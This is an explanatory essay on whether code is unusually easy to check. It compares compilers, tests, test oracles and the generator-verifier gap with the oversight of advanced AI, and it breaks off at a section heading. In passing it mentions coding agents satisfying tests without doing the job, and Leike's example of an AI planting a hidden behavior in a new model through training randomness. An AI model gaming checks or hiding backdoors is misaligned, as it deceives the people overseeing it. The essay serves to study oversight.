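# Is code unusually easy to check? Verifying software compared with verifying the behavior of advanced AI

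## How software is checked, and the argument built on it

Software verification means finding out whether a program does what its users need. Besides reading the code, programmers usually translate it into a form that a machine can run, use tools to search it for inconsistencies, try it on sample inputs and ask a colleague to review the change. Machines perform most of these steps, many in seconds, so a bad program often fails a check before anyone reviews it.

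These checks matter more now that AI systems write much of the code. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human intervention. Its supervisor can use compilers and tests to reject much of its bad work without reading it. Other things people may want from advanced AI, such as policy advice or judgments about which research to pursue, have no equivalent of a compiler. A recurring argument in debates about AI safety is therefore that coding agents are a special case, and that success in supervising them is weak evidence of how well people could supervise advanced AI in open-ended work. A small piece of code illustrates what this argument relies on.

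### A discount function and its checks

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent for a function, a named piece of a program that takes inputs and returns a result. This one should take a price and a discount and return what the customer pays. The request is a specification, a statement in ordinary or formal language of what a program should do. It leaves open whether a discount of 20 means 20 percent or 20 dollars, how to round half cents, and whether goods already on sale qualify. The owner means percentages and hasn't thought about rounding.

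The agent writes the function in TypeScript, a widely used language that adds declared types (number, text and so on) to JavaScript. The compiler, which translates source code into runnable form, checks the function first. It must parse the text before translating it, so a missing bracket or a garbled keyword produces an error message at once. This check takes a moment of computing time, but any grammatical code passes it, including a function that returns the full price every time.

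The type checker, which in TypeScript is part of the same tool as the parser, checks that each part of a program supplies the kind of value that other parts expect. If the checkout page passes the text "20%" where the function needs a number, the checker flags the line. Type-checking a large program takes longer than parsing it, but far less time than writing it. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026) reports that a full build of the VS Code editor, including type-checking, took 125.7 seconds with the previous version of the tool and 10.6 seconds with the new one. It also reports that type-checking on shared servers at Slack fell from about 7.5 minutes to 1.25. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but they show that the time a check takes depends partly on how much engineering has gone into the checker.

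Now suppose the agent misread the request and wrote a function that subtracts the discount percentage from the price as if it were a dollar amount. The inputs and the result are all numbers, so the code passes the type checker. A customer with 20 percent off a 50-dollar coat would pay 30 dollars instead of 40.

A unit test catches this. It calls one small piece of the program with chosen inputs and compares the result with an expected value. Here it supplies 50 and 20 and expects 40. The "Unit Testing" chapter of *Software Engineering at Google* describes such tests as fast, deterministic (the same code gives the same result each time) and easy to write alongside the code. Developers can therefore run them repeatedly as they work. A coding agent can also run them, read each failure and revise the code until the tests pass.

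Whether a test catches an error depends on its inputs. Had the test used a price of 100 and a discount of 20, it would have expected 80, and the faulty function would have returned 80. Test coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, would not have revealed the error either. The most common kind, statement coverage, records only whether some test reaches each line, so this test would have scored 100 percent by running the function's single line. Google's *TotT* (2008), a short guide for the company's testers, calls high coverage necessary but not sufficient, and adds that statement coverage does not count the distinct paths through a program. A shop with a members' discount and a seasonal discount could test each separately, reach every line, and never test a customer who has both.

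Unit tests also miss faults in how parts work together. The finished function probably fetches the customer's discount from another service, and a unit test usually replaces that service with a stand-in, called a test double. If the stand-in returns 20 but the real service stores the discount as 0.2, every unit test passes and the shop takes 0.2 percent off the coat, charging 49.90. Graves, in *Larger Testing*, a later chapter of the Google book, explains why such mismatches are common: the engineer who writes the stand-in usually did not write the part it replaces, and may be wrong about how that part behaves. Even an accurate stand-in becomes outdated when the real part changes.

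Integration tests run several real parts together. A test that buys the coat through the actual discount service and expects a charge of 40 dollars will expose the 0.2. Integration tests take much more time and effort than unit tests. According to the "Larger Testing" chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, large tests at Google have a default time limit of 15 minutes or an hour, and some run for days. They are also "flakier", meaning they more often fail for reasons unrelated to the code under test, because they depend on more machinery. When one breaks, it may be unclear which team should investigate.

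Testing cannot cover everything because, as Graves points out, the number of distinct scenarios can grow exponentially as a system gains parts. Some faults lie in the settings the code runs under, rather than in the code itself. Configuration changes are the leading cause of Google's major outages, Graves writes, and a global outage in 2013 resulted from a network configuration that nobody had tested. Tests can also miss what the shop owner wanted but did not say. If goods on sale should not have qualified for the discount, but the agent assumed that they did, every test built on that assumption passes.

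The last stage is human review, in which a colleague reads the change before it joins the product. The reviewer may know about the sale goods, or notice that the shop already has a function for rounding. Reviewers also look for qualities that tests do not measure. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI systems, gave agents from early 2025 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often produced code that worked but that the projects could not easily use, because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. Those agents are well out of date, but the finding is still relevant to what passing tests leave unchecked.

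Code review requires a skilled person's attention, and faster computers do not reduce the amount needed. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper on how to reward coding agents in training, rates expert review as faithful to what people want and hard to fool, but impossible to scale up. Engineers disagree about how much review they need. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, argues that reading every line was never the most effective way to validate a change. Reviewers also miss errors. A reviewer who shares the agent's misreading will approve it, and no reviewer can enforce a rule about half cents that the owner has not yet made. The Qwen Team observes that people often cannot state everything they expect of a program until they meet a case that violates their expectations.

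### The oracle problem

The faulty discount function returns 30 when run on 50 and 20. To reject that result, a tester must already have a reason, from outside the program, to expect 40. Testers use the term oracle for whatever decides whether an observed result is right, such as an expected value, a reference program or a human judge. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 work by William Howden. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling a system's correct behavior from incorrect behavior for a given input. Researchers have given it much less attention than the generation of test inputs, and the survey describes it as a bottleneck for automated testing. A machine can easily run the discount function on a million prices, but that is of little use unless something can tell which of the answers are right.

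Barr and colleagues formally define an oracle *D* as a partial function. It takes a record *a* of what the tester did and observed, and returns true (acceptable), false, or, for some records, no verdict. They compare *D* with an imaginary oracle *G*, the ground truth, which covers every record and is always right. *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*, so that it never accepts wrong behavior, and complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*, so that it never rejects correct behavior. In general, an oracle cannot be both.

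For the discount function, with price *p*, discount *d* and output *o*, a record is correct under the ground truth exactly when *o* = *p*(1 − *d*/100), setting aside rounding and sale goods. A unit test that expects 80 for a price of 100 and a discount of 20 agrees with this, but it covers only that record, so the function that subtracts the discount from the price also passes. Other tests are wrong even about the case they cover. Among coding tasks drawn from public software projects, the Qwen Team found tests whose expected output contained a typo, so a correct program would fail.

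Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from. The largest group, 317, concerned specified oracles, which check a program against a formal specification. For the discount function, the specification would be the formula above, written so that a machine can apply it. Someone has to write that specification, and Barr and colleagues note that practitioners seldom write any, especially formal ones.

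Another 245 publications dealt with derived oracles, which testers draw from some other artifact, such as an earlier version of the program, or from a known relationship between results. Checking such a relationship is called metamorphic testing. For example, if the price doubles and the percentage stays the same, the amount due should double too. The function that subtracts 20 turns 50 into 30 and 100 into 80, which is not twice 30, so the test reveals the fault without anyone working out a correct price. Metamorphic testing can miss faults too. The function that takes 0.2 percent off turns 50 into 49.90 and 100 into 99.80, so it passes.

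Implicit oracles, the subject of 76 publications, use knowledge that applies to nearly every program, mainly that crashes are bad. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many random inputs to see whether it crashes, needs no specification and is widely used by security testers. It would never find the coat priced at 30 dollars, because a wrong price doesn't cause a crash.

The remaining 56 publications dealt with the case in which no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge the output. According to Barr and colleagues, this is the normal situation for most testing in industry. People must decide beforehand what to expect and then examine the results, and this takes more work when the inputs are strange. Studies reviewed in the survey found that people judge results faster and more accurately when the test data look realistic. None of these sources is infallible. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem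 and the Teaching of Software Testing*, treats oracles as heuristics, useful aids that sometimes lead to the wrong decision.

A language-model coding agent asked for a function will often write the tests as well. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on the practice, stresses that two oracles can look identical but be based on different evidence. A test that expects 40 may take the figure from the shop's price list, while one that expects 30 may take it from running the faulty function, which will then pass. Older test generators deliberately recorded whatever the program currently did, assuming it was correct, to detect later changes. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites evidence that language models also tend to base tests on what the code does rather than what its author intended. In one study that it summarizes, tests that a model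 generated from faulty code caught about 14 percent of faults, down from 25 percent, on benchmarks of single functions.

### The argument in four premises

Several writers trace the success of coding agents to the checks just described. Brooker (2026), an engineer who blogs about software, proposes a "feedback loop hypothesis" that in the long run agents will find tasks easy when they get effective feedback and hard when they don't, and that the supply of accurate feedback will limit what they can do. Willison (2025) quotes a similar argument from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who holds that a task suits training when a system can restart it, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each one. A discount function with good unit tests meets all these conditions.

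Other software work lacks a comparable feedback loop. Beckett (2026), in *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering*, gives the example of restructuring a database that is split across many machines and in use by customers. Models still struggle with this kind of task, and Beckett attributes this less to a shortage of training examples than to the lack of feedback.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute apply this contrast to AI safety in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They class writing code for an experiment as a "crisp" task, one with clear criteria of success on which experts agree. Deciding whether an advanced AI is safe involves many tasks that lack such criteria. They add that in most fields, later results expose earlier mistakes. An over-optimistic verdict on an AI, however, could put a dangerous system into use before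 anyone found the mistake.

Joined together, claims of this kind make an argument with four premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. Checking code is far cheaper than writing it, and the result of the check is nearly conclusive.
2. Checking the open-ended behavior of an advanced AI is neither cheap nor nearly conclusive.
3. Supervision of coding agents works because checking code is cheap and nearly conclusive.
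4. The success of that supervision is therefore weak evidence about whether people can supervise advanced AI.

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If compilers and tests would make the supervision of coding agents succeed whether or not people can supervise advanced AI in open-ended work, that success is only weak evidence for the hypothesis that they can. For illustration, if success had a 95 percent chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and a 90 percent chance if it is false, someone who began with 50 percent confidence in the hypothesis should move to about 51 percent.

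Each part of the argument is open to objection. The first premise is that code is easy to check, but the Qwen Team objects that agents now produce complex programs so easily that checking them reliably has become the harder job, and that tests only approximate what people want. The second premise is that advanced AI is hard to check. Some people expect engineers to test it and patch its faults as they do with any other technology, a view that the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes in order to challenge it. The third premise is that supervision of coding agents works because their code is easy to check. One objection is that agents can learn to satisfy the tests without doing the job, so supervisors also have to watch how the agents work. An objection to the conclusion is that an AI that learns to do honest work where people can check it may go on doing honest work where they cannot. This kind of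 generalization is one of two routes that Bowkis and colleagues consider for tasks that people cannot judge reliably.

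## When checking an answer is easier than producing one

The claim that code is easy to check draws on the more general observation that recognizing a right answer often takes less work than finding one. The generator–verifier gap is how much less work it takes to check an answer, to a stated confidence, than to produce it. The same task can have a large gap or none, depending on what counts as work, how often the check may err, and which answers it must handle.

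### What the gap depends on

Let *G* be the effort needed to produce a right answer. A check accepts or rejects a candidate answer, and *C* is the class of candidates it may face. Let *α* be the highest tolerable chance that the check accepts a wrong candidate, and *β* the highest tolerable chance that it rejects a right one. Let *V*(*C*, *α*, *β*) be the least effort a check needs to stay within both limits on *C*. The gap is *G*/*V*, so a gap of 10 means that checking takes a tenth of the effort of producing.

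A check that is easy to run is of little use if *α* is high. The type checker takes almost no effort to run on the discount function, but it accepts every wrong formula that turns numbers into a number, so its *α* for checking whether the price is right is 1. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the target for an AI system that checks proofs is to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the share of valid ones rejected below a small limit. The paper also explains that when an AI system builds on its own earlier results, false ones that pass a weak check accumulate and ruin the whole run.

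The chance that an accepted answer is right also depends on the share of candidates that are right. Suppose a check accepts 95 percent of right candidates and 10 percent of wrong ones. If half the candidates are right, about 90 percent of the accepted ones are right. If only one in 100 is right, that falls to about 9 percent.

The class *C* matters just as much. Suppose the shop owner knows that the agent has written one of three functions: the correct one, one that subtracts the discount as dollars, or one that always returns the full price. A single test with a price of 50 and a discount of 20 identifies the function, because the three return 40, 30 and 50 respectively. If the agent could have written any function, the same test shows very little, since a function can return 40 for that input and wrong answers for every other.

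Finally, producing and checking have to be measured in the same unit to be compared. If a programmer takes ten hours to write a feature and a colleague takes two to review it, the gap is a factor of 5. If an agent writes the same feature for a few cents of computing, the two hours of review cost more than the writing, although reviewing has not become any harder. This helps explain why *The Verification Horizon* describes the old asymmetry as reversing for coding agents.

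### Sudoku, factoring, and P and NP

Anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid in 27 short steps, by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9. A puzzle with 50 empty cells has 9⁵⁰ possible fillings, and although solvers use logic to avoid trying most of them, solving still takes far more work than checking. The gap is even larger for factoring. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a blog post, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible.

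Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which, whenever the answer is yes, there is a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, if the question is whether a Sudoku puzzle, on a grid of any size, has a solution, the certificate is the completed grid. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, and so are easy to check but hard to solve, though nobody has proved it.

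*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any check can also serve as a crude way to produce answers, by proposing candidates one after another and keeping the first that passes. The extra difficulty of producing an answer is therefore the work of searching for it, and the question of P and NP is whether a cleverer method can always avoid that search. The paper adds that when the check is only an approximate judgment of quality, as it can be outside mathematics, choosing the highest-rated candidates raises average quality but doesn't guarantee that any of them is right.

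The theory supports the first premise less than it may seem to. It applies to a task only once someone has stated exactly what counts as a solution, and the shop owner has not done so for half cents or for goods on sale. NP also contains only problems whose yes-answers are easy to check, so it can't show that most tasks are easy to check.

### Wei's five conditions

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, calls the general pattern the "asymmetry of verification" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He also gives cases in which it disappears or reverses. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

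Wei's interest is in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and receives a reward for the good ones. His "verifier's law" states that the easier a task's results are to check, the easier it is to train AI to do the task, in direct proportion. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
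2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by quality.

Wei's explanation is that neural networks learn most when training has many steps and each step provides a lot of information. He cites the history of AI benchmarks as evidence, since most of them are easy to verify and have been solved. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with the easy-to-check ones on which AI has done well.

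Software includes tasks at both ends of Wei's scale. A contest problem requires a short program that turns stated inputs into stated outputs. A bug fix in a large project changes a few parts of an existing system. A new product starts from an idea and a few pages of description.

| Condition | Contest problem | Bug fix in a large project | New product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Mostly | No |
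| Fast to verify | Yes, seconds | Partly, often minutes | No |
| Scalable to verify | Yes | Yes, at a cost in computing | Partly |
| Low noise | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Continuous reward | No, pass or fail | Usually pass or fail | Partly, people can compare versions |

The contest problem meets the first three conditions almost perfectly, and the fourth as well if the tests cover edge cases. It lacks a continuous reward. Wei answers that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems produces a graded score. That score can rank models, but it can't show which of two failed programs came closer to working.

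For the bug fix, the project's history often supplies a test. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, describes a pipeline that takes a repair a project has already accepted and separates it from the tests that came with it. Those tests must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. An agent then attempts the same repair, and the tests determine whether it succeeded. The result is clear, but *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, calls running the tests an important bottleneck.

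The tests are also noisy. A reasonable solution can fail because a project's developers may have agreed on what a repair should do in conversations that the written task leaves out. When the Qwen Team used an AI judge to remove tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and trained a model on the rest, the model improved on two of three public benchmarks and did about as well on the third. Defective tasks were much more common among those that a model never solved, so some tasks seemed difficult because their checks were faulty. These results support Wei's fourth condition, since noise in the check made training less effective.

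Some software, such as code that has to run faster, can be scored on a continuous scale, but test designers don't always do this. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend their own code over several steps, measures how much an agent has sped up a library and then converts the measurement to pass or fail. The reward is *c* × *v*, where *c* is 1 if the outputs are correct and *v* is 1 if the speedup exceeds a threshold. An agent that just misses the threshold therefore gets zero, the same as one that achieves no speedup.

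Checking is hardest for a new product. Wei writes that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but that any layperson can quickly verify whether it is working properly. A layperson can see whether photos load, but it takes much more work to establish whether private photos stay private or whether the site will survive a sudden crowd of users. The gap between the effort of producing and checking is therefore large for some properties of a product and small for others. The Qwen Team finds that for long projects the specification barely constrains the details and that no test suite written in advance can cover what people want, so it has another AI agent inspect the finished code over several rounds. Training data selected by that agent worked better than data selected at random, which shows that its judgments contain some information. However, random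 selection is a weak baseline, and the Qwen Team itself calls the method approximate.

*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) uses the same features of code to explain why language models do well at it. A model proposes programs by statistical pattern matching, and an independent compiler, type checker or test suite checks them without having to find the solution. This division of work isn't possible in areas without an independent check, and the paper concludes that success with code does not show that language models reason in any general sense. This reasoning is close to the argument that coding agents are a special case, but it applies much better to the contest problem than to the new product.

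### Paying for the check in advance

Reading a stranger's program closely enough to trust it can take as long as writing one. Wei observes that people can make such checking easier by "front-loading" the work, or doing some of it before there is any answer to check. Examples include writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or test cases for a programming exercise.

Suppose an engineer spends 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, writing a test suite that takes one minute to run. If the engineer runs it on 1,000 candidates, each check takes an average of 3.4 minutes, including 2.4 minutes of writing time. In general, if a suite takes *F* minutes to write and *r* minutes to run, the average time per check for *n* candidates is *F*/*n* + *r*. That is about four hours for ten candidates, and 40 hours and one minute for one. If a reviewer could judge each candidate by reading it for 30 minutes, the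 suite would take less total time than reading once there were about 83 candidates.

Training produces very large numbers of candidates because a model attempts the same task repeatedly. A popular contest problem also attracts very many. A company that wants one billing system has far fewer, but its test suite remains worthwhile if it also checks every later change to the system. The suite is less worthwhile when the requirements change, because somebody must then revise the tests. If each change in the billing rules affects a tenth of the suite, the engineer spends about four hours on tests each time.

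Front-loading also does not remove the need to decide what the program should do. The engineer makes those decisions during the 40 hours, and a mistake made then affects all 1,000 checks. The tests themselves are hard to check. The Qwen Team compared its AI judge with human labels, using a 100-point measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The judge scored up to about 95 on whether a task's instructions were clear, but up to about 81 on whether the tests matched the instructions.

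### Leike's general claim

Some researchers expect checking an answer to be easier than producing one in most fields where people would want help from AI. Jan Leike, who then led work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI, gave the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation" as one of five reasons for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). If the principle holds for alignment research, people could let AI systems produce the research and spend their own time judging it.

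Leike supports the principle with examples from several fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers spend much less time assessing employees than the employees spend working. He also notes that because few people can measure the contents of a nutritional supplement, the market is full of supplements that don't contain what their labels promise.

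Leike's only figures concern academic research. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet when the conference had separate committees judge the same papers, they agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 percent, so the reviews do seem to contain real information, though less than the 77 percent suggests. Committees can also agree and be wrong if they share a blind spot. Leike limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

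He also names exceptions. Signing your name is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than finding out whether scrambled data contains one. Evaluation may also become much harder if whoever produced the answer wants to deceive the evaluator. For example, an AI system could plant a hidden behavior in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and an evaluator who didn't know about the trick would find nothing wrong with the training code.

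Leike's other caveat is that if people fear a program contains an attack, they can't safely run it until they have reviewed it. In that situation, he writes, rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. The checks that make code easy to supervise therefore depend partly on the supervisor being willing to run it, or having a sealed environment where a mistake does no harm.

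In an early objection, a commenter in a forum discussion of Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that selecting research that looks promising to a human reviewer also selects research that fools the reviewer. In terms of the gap, selection changes the class *C*, so a reviewer who is reliable on ordinary papers may face a growing share of papers they misjudge.

### Programs that halt

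John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, challenges the principle itself in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He accepts that checking is easier than solving for hard problems in NP, but points out that NP consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check. These problems therefore show only that verification is easier than generation when verification is easy.

His counterexample is the property of halting, which a program has if it eventually stops. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since one that prints a word and ends will do, but verifying that an arbitrary program halts is impossible in general. If a checker always gave the right verdict, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, loops forever if the verdict is "halts", and stops if the verdict is "runs forever". The checker's verdict on this program would be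 wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher and a former colleague of Leike's at OpenAI, replied that the example shows only that borderline cases are hard. He compared it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a 12-inch pile, but telling whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies takes precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall". A customer who receives a borderline pile can ask for a taller one, and a supervisor who receives a program that might or might not halt can likewise reject it and ask for one that clearly does.

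Software engineers already make checking easier by restricting what they accept to a class that a machine can check. Commenters on Wentworth's post note that most websites don't let users write raw HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to verify that it is harmless. The sites accept a simpler format instead. A reply to the essay *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* describes the same idea for security. The halting problem rules out an analyzer that correctly sorts every program into secure and insecure, but not one that labels some programs secure and others insecure, and returns the rest to their authors for improvement.

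Rejecting unclear answers means accepting a high *β*, since some of the rejected programs were correct. This matters little when an AI system can easily produce another attempt. The strategy fails if no clear answer exists, or if the supervisor mistakes an unclear answer for a clear one.

Wentworth's rejoinder focuses on the second of these failures. He argues that verification becomes hard when there is an adversary, open or hidden, because the check must then work for any input the adversary might choose. An adversary would avoid answers that look borderline and search for ones that fool both the check and the person using it. He adds that everyday experience makes checking seem easier than it is, because people tend to delegate jobs whose results they can check. Reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. If missing an error carried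 a death sentence, he writes, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review.

Christiano answered that under such a penalty for errors nobody would be competent to write papers either. He granted that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because a defender has to examine every place where an attacker could have hidden a flaw. But he argued that the defender can still take advantage of checking being easier than producing by asking an AI system to search for flaws, since a correct claim that a program has a security flaw is usually easy to confirm. If the argument for the claim is too hard to follow, the AI system can demonstrate the flaw by breaking into the system. Christiano had also looked at results from a contest for C programs with concealed malicious behavior, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly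 quickly once somebody pointed them out.

Wentworth doubted that a lack of counterexamples meant much, because people would usually fail to notice a flaw that is hard to verify. Christiano replied that researchers can still look for flaws that take one hour to confirm, then ten, then 100, and can work in fields such as software security, where an attack eventually shows that a flaw is real. His proposal makes part of the dispute testable. But software is a favorable test case, since few other fields let someone prove a flaw by demonstrating it.

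Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, objected to Wentworth's use of complexity theory. P and NP are classes of problems, she wrote, and a problem can have many proof systems (agreed forms of evidence and ways to check them). In a particular system, producing evidence may well be easier than checking it. But if an algorithm *A* can find evidence for every yes-answer and report when there is none, one can define a new proof system in which the evidence is blank and the checker runs *A*. Checking in the new system is no harder than producing evidence was in the old one, so verification is never harder than generation if the proof system can be chosen freely.

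Kosoy's result concerns a different task from Wentworth's. Her generator must find evidence about a problem it is given, whereas Wentworth's may choose any program. No algorithm *A* exists for halting, because it would have to recognize every program that never stops. Her argument does show that the difficulty of checking often comes from missing evidence. Someone given only the product of two large primes will find it very hard to verify that it has exactly two prime factors, although making it took only a multiplication. Checking becomes easy if the maker also hands over the two primes.

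*Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (2026) proves a formal version of this point for programs that generate test data at random. If a fast program generates the members of some set, the random bits it used to produce an item can certify that the item belongs to the set. The checker runs the generator on the same bits and sees whether the same item comes out. The proof requires a generator that produces only members of the set. Nothing guarantees that everything an AI agent writes is correct, so replaying its random choices would reproduce its program along with any errors. A supervisor would need evidence about the program itself, such as tests or a formal proof.

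Wentworth returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), tracing much of his difference with Christiano over AI to Christiano's belief that verification is generally easy, which would make it reasonable to delegate alignment research to AI. Wentworth thinks that most of the goods in his own house are bad in ways he hasn't noticed, such as a chair and screen whose positions give him a sore neck hours later. Someone pointed out in reply that "verification is easy" and "verification is easier than generation" are separate claims. A person who can't see every fault in a refrigerator may still find it much easier to evaluate one than to build a better one.

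The same distinction follows from the definition of the gap. If a system takes 10,000 hours to produce and 1,000 to check, the gap is 10, but a supervisor with 100 hours still can't check it. Supervision requires *V* to fit within the supervisor's available time, which a large gap doesn't guarantee. Wentworth answered the reply by saying that he need not show that most properties are hard to verify, because one such property is enough to block safe delegation if people's survival depends on it.

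### Finding a flaw and showing that there is none

Christiano's best example, confirming a security flaw, and Wentworth's emphasis on "any input" concern claims of different forms. A single input that makes a program misbehave proves that it has a flaw, but the claim that it has no flaw covers every input. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) takes its title from logicians' labels for the two forms. A claim that some case passes a mechanical check is Σ₁, and a claim that every case in an endless list passes is Π₁. Running a program on one input settles what it does on that input within a given number of steps, but not what it does on every input, so testing and formal proof establish different things.

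Researchers can overlook the difference even in technical work. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) examines claims that a program is the smallest possible for its job. Such a claim has two parts: a program of the stated size works, and no smaller one does. Anyone can check the first part by testing the program, but the second part concerns every smaller program. The paper's team built a system to produce such results and gave the first part three independent layers of verification. They then noticed that 121 of their claims about the second part rested on a solver's unchecked output.

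Finding one flaw can be much easier than finding all of them. Suppose a program contains ten flaws and a reviewer has a 50 percent chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The reviewer then has a 99.9 percent chance of finding at least one flaw, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of finding all ten.

Under these assumptions, ten independent rounds of review have about a 99 percent chance of finding all ten flaws. But more rounds won't reveal a flaw that the reviewer has no chance of recognizing, and an adversary would choose that kind. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued to Christiano that if an AI system reports a problem, waits for the repair and then reports another, people can never be sure that the program does what they want. Leike (2023) accepted a similar limit in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He said that a person can confirm each bug an AI assistant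 points out, but that the assistant might not find all of them.

A supervisor needs only one confirmed flaw to reject a piece of work or to give a model a low reward in training, and flaws in code are exceptionally easy to confirm. To put the work into use, the supervisor needs reason to believe that no unacceptable flaw remains. A search that finds nothing supports that belief only to the extent that it would have found such a flaw if there had been one.

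How confident we must be in a program depends on how much harm a missed flaw could do. Christiano argued that delegating work to AI requires only a "meaningful probability of being caught," and for much ordinary software this is reasonable. If a shop's pricing function charges a customer 30 dollars for a 40-dollar coat, the owner loses ten dollars and has the function repaired once the bookkeeper notices. That standard is much too weak for a program that controls a radiation machine, or for code that might hide a security hole, which an attacker needs to use only once.

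## What running a program establishes, and what a proof adds

Running a program shows what it does on the inputs someone tries. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra concluded that testing can show "the presence of bugs" but never "their absence". Programmers still quote the remark, usually without the arithmetic that led him to it.

### Counting the inputs

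Dijkstra's example was a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-digit binary integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, about 18 million billion. Each took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime. Dijkstra explained that its users still needed every possible result to be right, because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for.

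Faster hardware has since made this test feasible. A processor core that does a billion multiplications a second would finish in about 208 days, and a thousand cores would need five hours. But programs now commonly use 64-bit integers, and a function that takes two of them has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years, or about ten billion years if a trillion machines shared the work.

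Dijkstra's "never" is too strong for functions with few inputs. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, points out that a tester can prove such a function correct by trying every input. If the online shop's discount function accepts only prices in whole cents up to 1,000 dollars and whole percentages from 0 to 100, it has about 10 million inputs, and a laptop can run them all in seconds. The tester still needs an oracle to supply the 10 million correct answers. In practice the oracle is a second program that applies the formula, and someone has to check that program too.

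Large programs are a harder case. Dijkstra wrote that if each component has a chance *p* of being correct, the chance that a program of *N* components is correct is something like *p*ᴺ. A program with 1,000 components, each 99.9 percent likely to be correct, has about a 37 percent chance of being correct.

### What a series of clean runs supports

Testers who can't try every input can still estimate how often a program fails. Suppose it fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester draws *n* inputs at random from that same use. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, finds the largest failure rate that is still compatible with *n* clean runs by setting this chance to 5 percent:

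(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who has seen 3,000 clean runs can claim with 95 percent confidence that the program fails on less than 0.1 percent of inputs. If the true failure rate were 0.1 percent or more, 3,000 runs would all be clean at most one time in 20.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes it as very accurate for large *n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges surgeons to remember it when they have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

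Even if testing bounds the failure rate at 0.1 percent, a shop that takes 10,000 orders a day could charge up to ten customers the wrong amount every day. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten requires ten times as many clean runs.

The rule also depends on conditions that software tests often fail to meet. The inputs must be a random sample of real use, but the author of a test suite picks the cases that come to mind. If 3,000 tests of the discount function all use prices in whole dollars, they don't test how it rounds half cents. The oracle must detect every failure. The program must stay the same. A repair may introduce a new fault, so strictly the count starts again after each repair. The estimate applies to ordinary customers, who encounter faults by chance, and not to an attacker who knows which input opens a security hole and will use it every time.

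### Failures too rare to test for

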